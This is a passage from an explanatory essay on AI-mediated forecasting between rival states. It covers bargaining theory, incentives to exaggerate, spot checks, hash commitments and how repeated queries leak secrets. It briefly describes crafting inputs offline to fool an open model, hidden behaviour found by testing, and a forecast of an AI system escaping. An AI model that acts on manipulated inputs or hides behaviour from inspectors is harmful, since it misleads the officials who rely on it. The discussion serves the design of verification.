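|---|---|---|
| Forecast that A wins | 300 / 600 = 50% | 450 / 750 = 60% |
| What war seems worth to B | 50 − 20 = $30 billion | 40 − 20 = $20 billion |
| The most A can demand in a peaceful deal | $70 billion | $80 billion |

A could gain up to $10 billion by overstating how many missiles it has. The forecast would then be wrong even if the computation were perfectly secret and every signature valid. B has the same incentive, and if it also enters 450, the forecast returns to 50 per cent, but neither side can trust it. If B instead learns to discount A's figures, it will also disbelieve A when A really has 450 missiles.

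A can sometimes mislead the forecaster without entering anything false. Shumailov and colleagues warn that anyone with a copy of an open model can search offline for inputs that fool it. A could try hundreds of versions of a test report on its own copy, changing the order and the emphasis, and submit the one that gives the lowest forecast. The two governments could make this harder by requiring all secret files from both sides to follow the same fixed template, including headings and units.

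### What bargaining theory rules out

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a theorem about a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an item is worth to them. If it is uncertain whether a sale is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens unless an outsider adds money.

People can design procedures in which honesty is each side's best choice, but some good deals will then fail. The theorem therefore does not imply that rivals will always lie to a shared machine. It also does not apply directly to war, because it assumes that a sale may not be worth making, whereas both states in Fearon's example know that some peaceful split is better than fighting.

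Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), worked out what happens when war is the alternative to a deal and either state can reject any agreement. Suppose each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. A strong state beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time, and equals have even chances. A strong state therefore expects to win

0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65 per cent

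of the time. If the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10, a strong state will not accept less than 55 on average. In a procedure that never ends in war, a weak state must get just as much, because otherwise it would pretend to be strong. Both states then need 55, and there is only 100 to divide.

Therefore, no procedure can guarantee peace in this case, not even a perfectly confidential AI mediator. The proof covers such a mediator because it shows that any bargaining procedure is equivalent to one in which both sides report privately to a neutral machine. If war costs each side 20, however, each needs only 45, so an even split works. An outsider can also solve the original problem by adding 10 to the prize. If the odds of winning are public and only the costs of war are secret, a split that matches the odds is always acceptable to both sides.

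These limits apply to claims that nobody can check. If B can verify A's strength, A no longer gains by exaggerating it, so checking the inputs may do more for peace than using a cleverer mediator.

Fearon's other explanation for war would apply even if all inputs were honest, because it does not depend on secrets. A state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it won't exploit its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this problem, even more than private information, creates a significant risk of war as one state approaches superhuman AI. An honest forecast that A will be far ahead in two years could give B a reason to attack this year.

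### Making false inputs riskier

The most direct remedy is for B to check a random sample of what A enters. Suppose A submits a numbered list of 450 missiles, publishes its hash, and then has to show B ten that B picks at random. If 150 of the listed missiles do not exist, B has a better than 98 per cent chance of picking at least one of those. A reveals the locations of ten missiles but not the rest.

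Checking a list can catch exaggeration but not concealment, because it cannot reveal missiles that A left off. Safety tests have a similar problem, because A could submit 500 genuine results and leave out 20 alarming ones. To make omissions visible, A's software could publish a hash at the start of every test, before anyone knows the result. B would then know how many tests to expect and could ask to see any of the results. A might still run its riskiest tests on a computer that B doesn't know about.

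If B cannot check a secret now, A can promise to reveal it later. Duddu and He's system signs a hash of each private input. When A retires the missile or releases the AI system, it hands over the original file, and B checks that the file's hash matches the signed one. A match shows that the file is unchanged. The file could still be false, but by then B may have photographs, defectors' accounts or the released system itself to compare it with. If A refuses to hand over the file, B should treat it as false.

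Penalties add to the deterrent, but for important questions they may have to be impossibly large. If a lie is worth $10 billion and B has a 30 per cent chance of proving it, the penalty has to be more than

10 / 0.30 ≈ $33 billion

With a spot check that works 98 per cent of the time, a deposit of a little over $10 billion is enough. Neither government is likely to place either sum with a neutral bank. Reputation may be a more realistic penalty, since Fearon notes that announcements can be informative when states deal with each other often enough in similar situations. A and B could start with dozens of minor questions whose secret inputs they reveal within a year. A good record would still be weak evidence of honesty in a crisis where one lie could decide a war.

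The safest remedy is to publish several forecasts, with and without each side's secrets. These are again invented figures for the chance that A's system escapes:

| Evidence the forecaster reads | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Public evidence only | 15% |
| Public evidence and A's secrets | 4% |
| Public evidence and B's secrets | 22% |
| All of it | 6% |

Officials in B can see that A's secret files cut the odds to about a quarter, and can decide how much to trust those files. Both sides can still use the 15 per cent forecast without having to accept the 6 per cent one.

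### How repeated questions reveal a secret

Publishing several forecasts has a cost, because the gap between 15 and 4 per cent tells B that A has strongly reassuring evidence. A patient questioner can learn much more. Return to the missile formula, and suppose that A really has 450 missiles and that the system rounds every forecast to the nearest 10 per cent. B can change its own entry and ask again:

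| Missiles B enters | Forecast that A wins | What B learns about A's missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60% | Between 367 and 557 |
| 360 | 60% | At least 440 |
| 370 | 50% | At most 452 |

Three questions have narrowed A's secret to between 440 and 452, although no answer mentioned missiles. A language model has no such simple formula, but if its weights are public, B can run its own copy with different guesses about A's file and see which guesses give the same forecasts. Open weights make a forecaster much easier to trust, but they also make this kind of spying easier.

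The time a model takes to answer can also reveal information, since longer answers take longer to write. Duddu and He prevented this by making the model pad every answer to the same length.

A and B can limit the leaks by agreeing on all the questions in advance and letting each side submit its secret file only once per round, so that neither side can change its file after seeing an answer. If the system gives 20 forecasts a year, each with eleven possible values, together they carry at most about 70 bits, or roughly nine letters of ordinary computer text. But a single bit can reveal whether A has a spy in B's cabinet, so before approving each question, both governments have to check it for what it might reveal as well as for slanted wording.

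The forecaster's written reasoning would leak more than its numbers would, so only the owner of a secret should see reasoning that draws on it. If the secret is A's, B would have to accept the forecast without seeing the reasoning behind it.

Strict limits on questions also make it harder to find hidden behaviour in the model, because the search works best when inspectors can ask hundreds of related questions. A and B can avoid most of this problem by running those tests on invented files that look like the real ones. The model would read the real secrets only after it had passed, and would then answer only the agreed questions.
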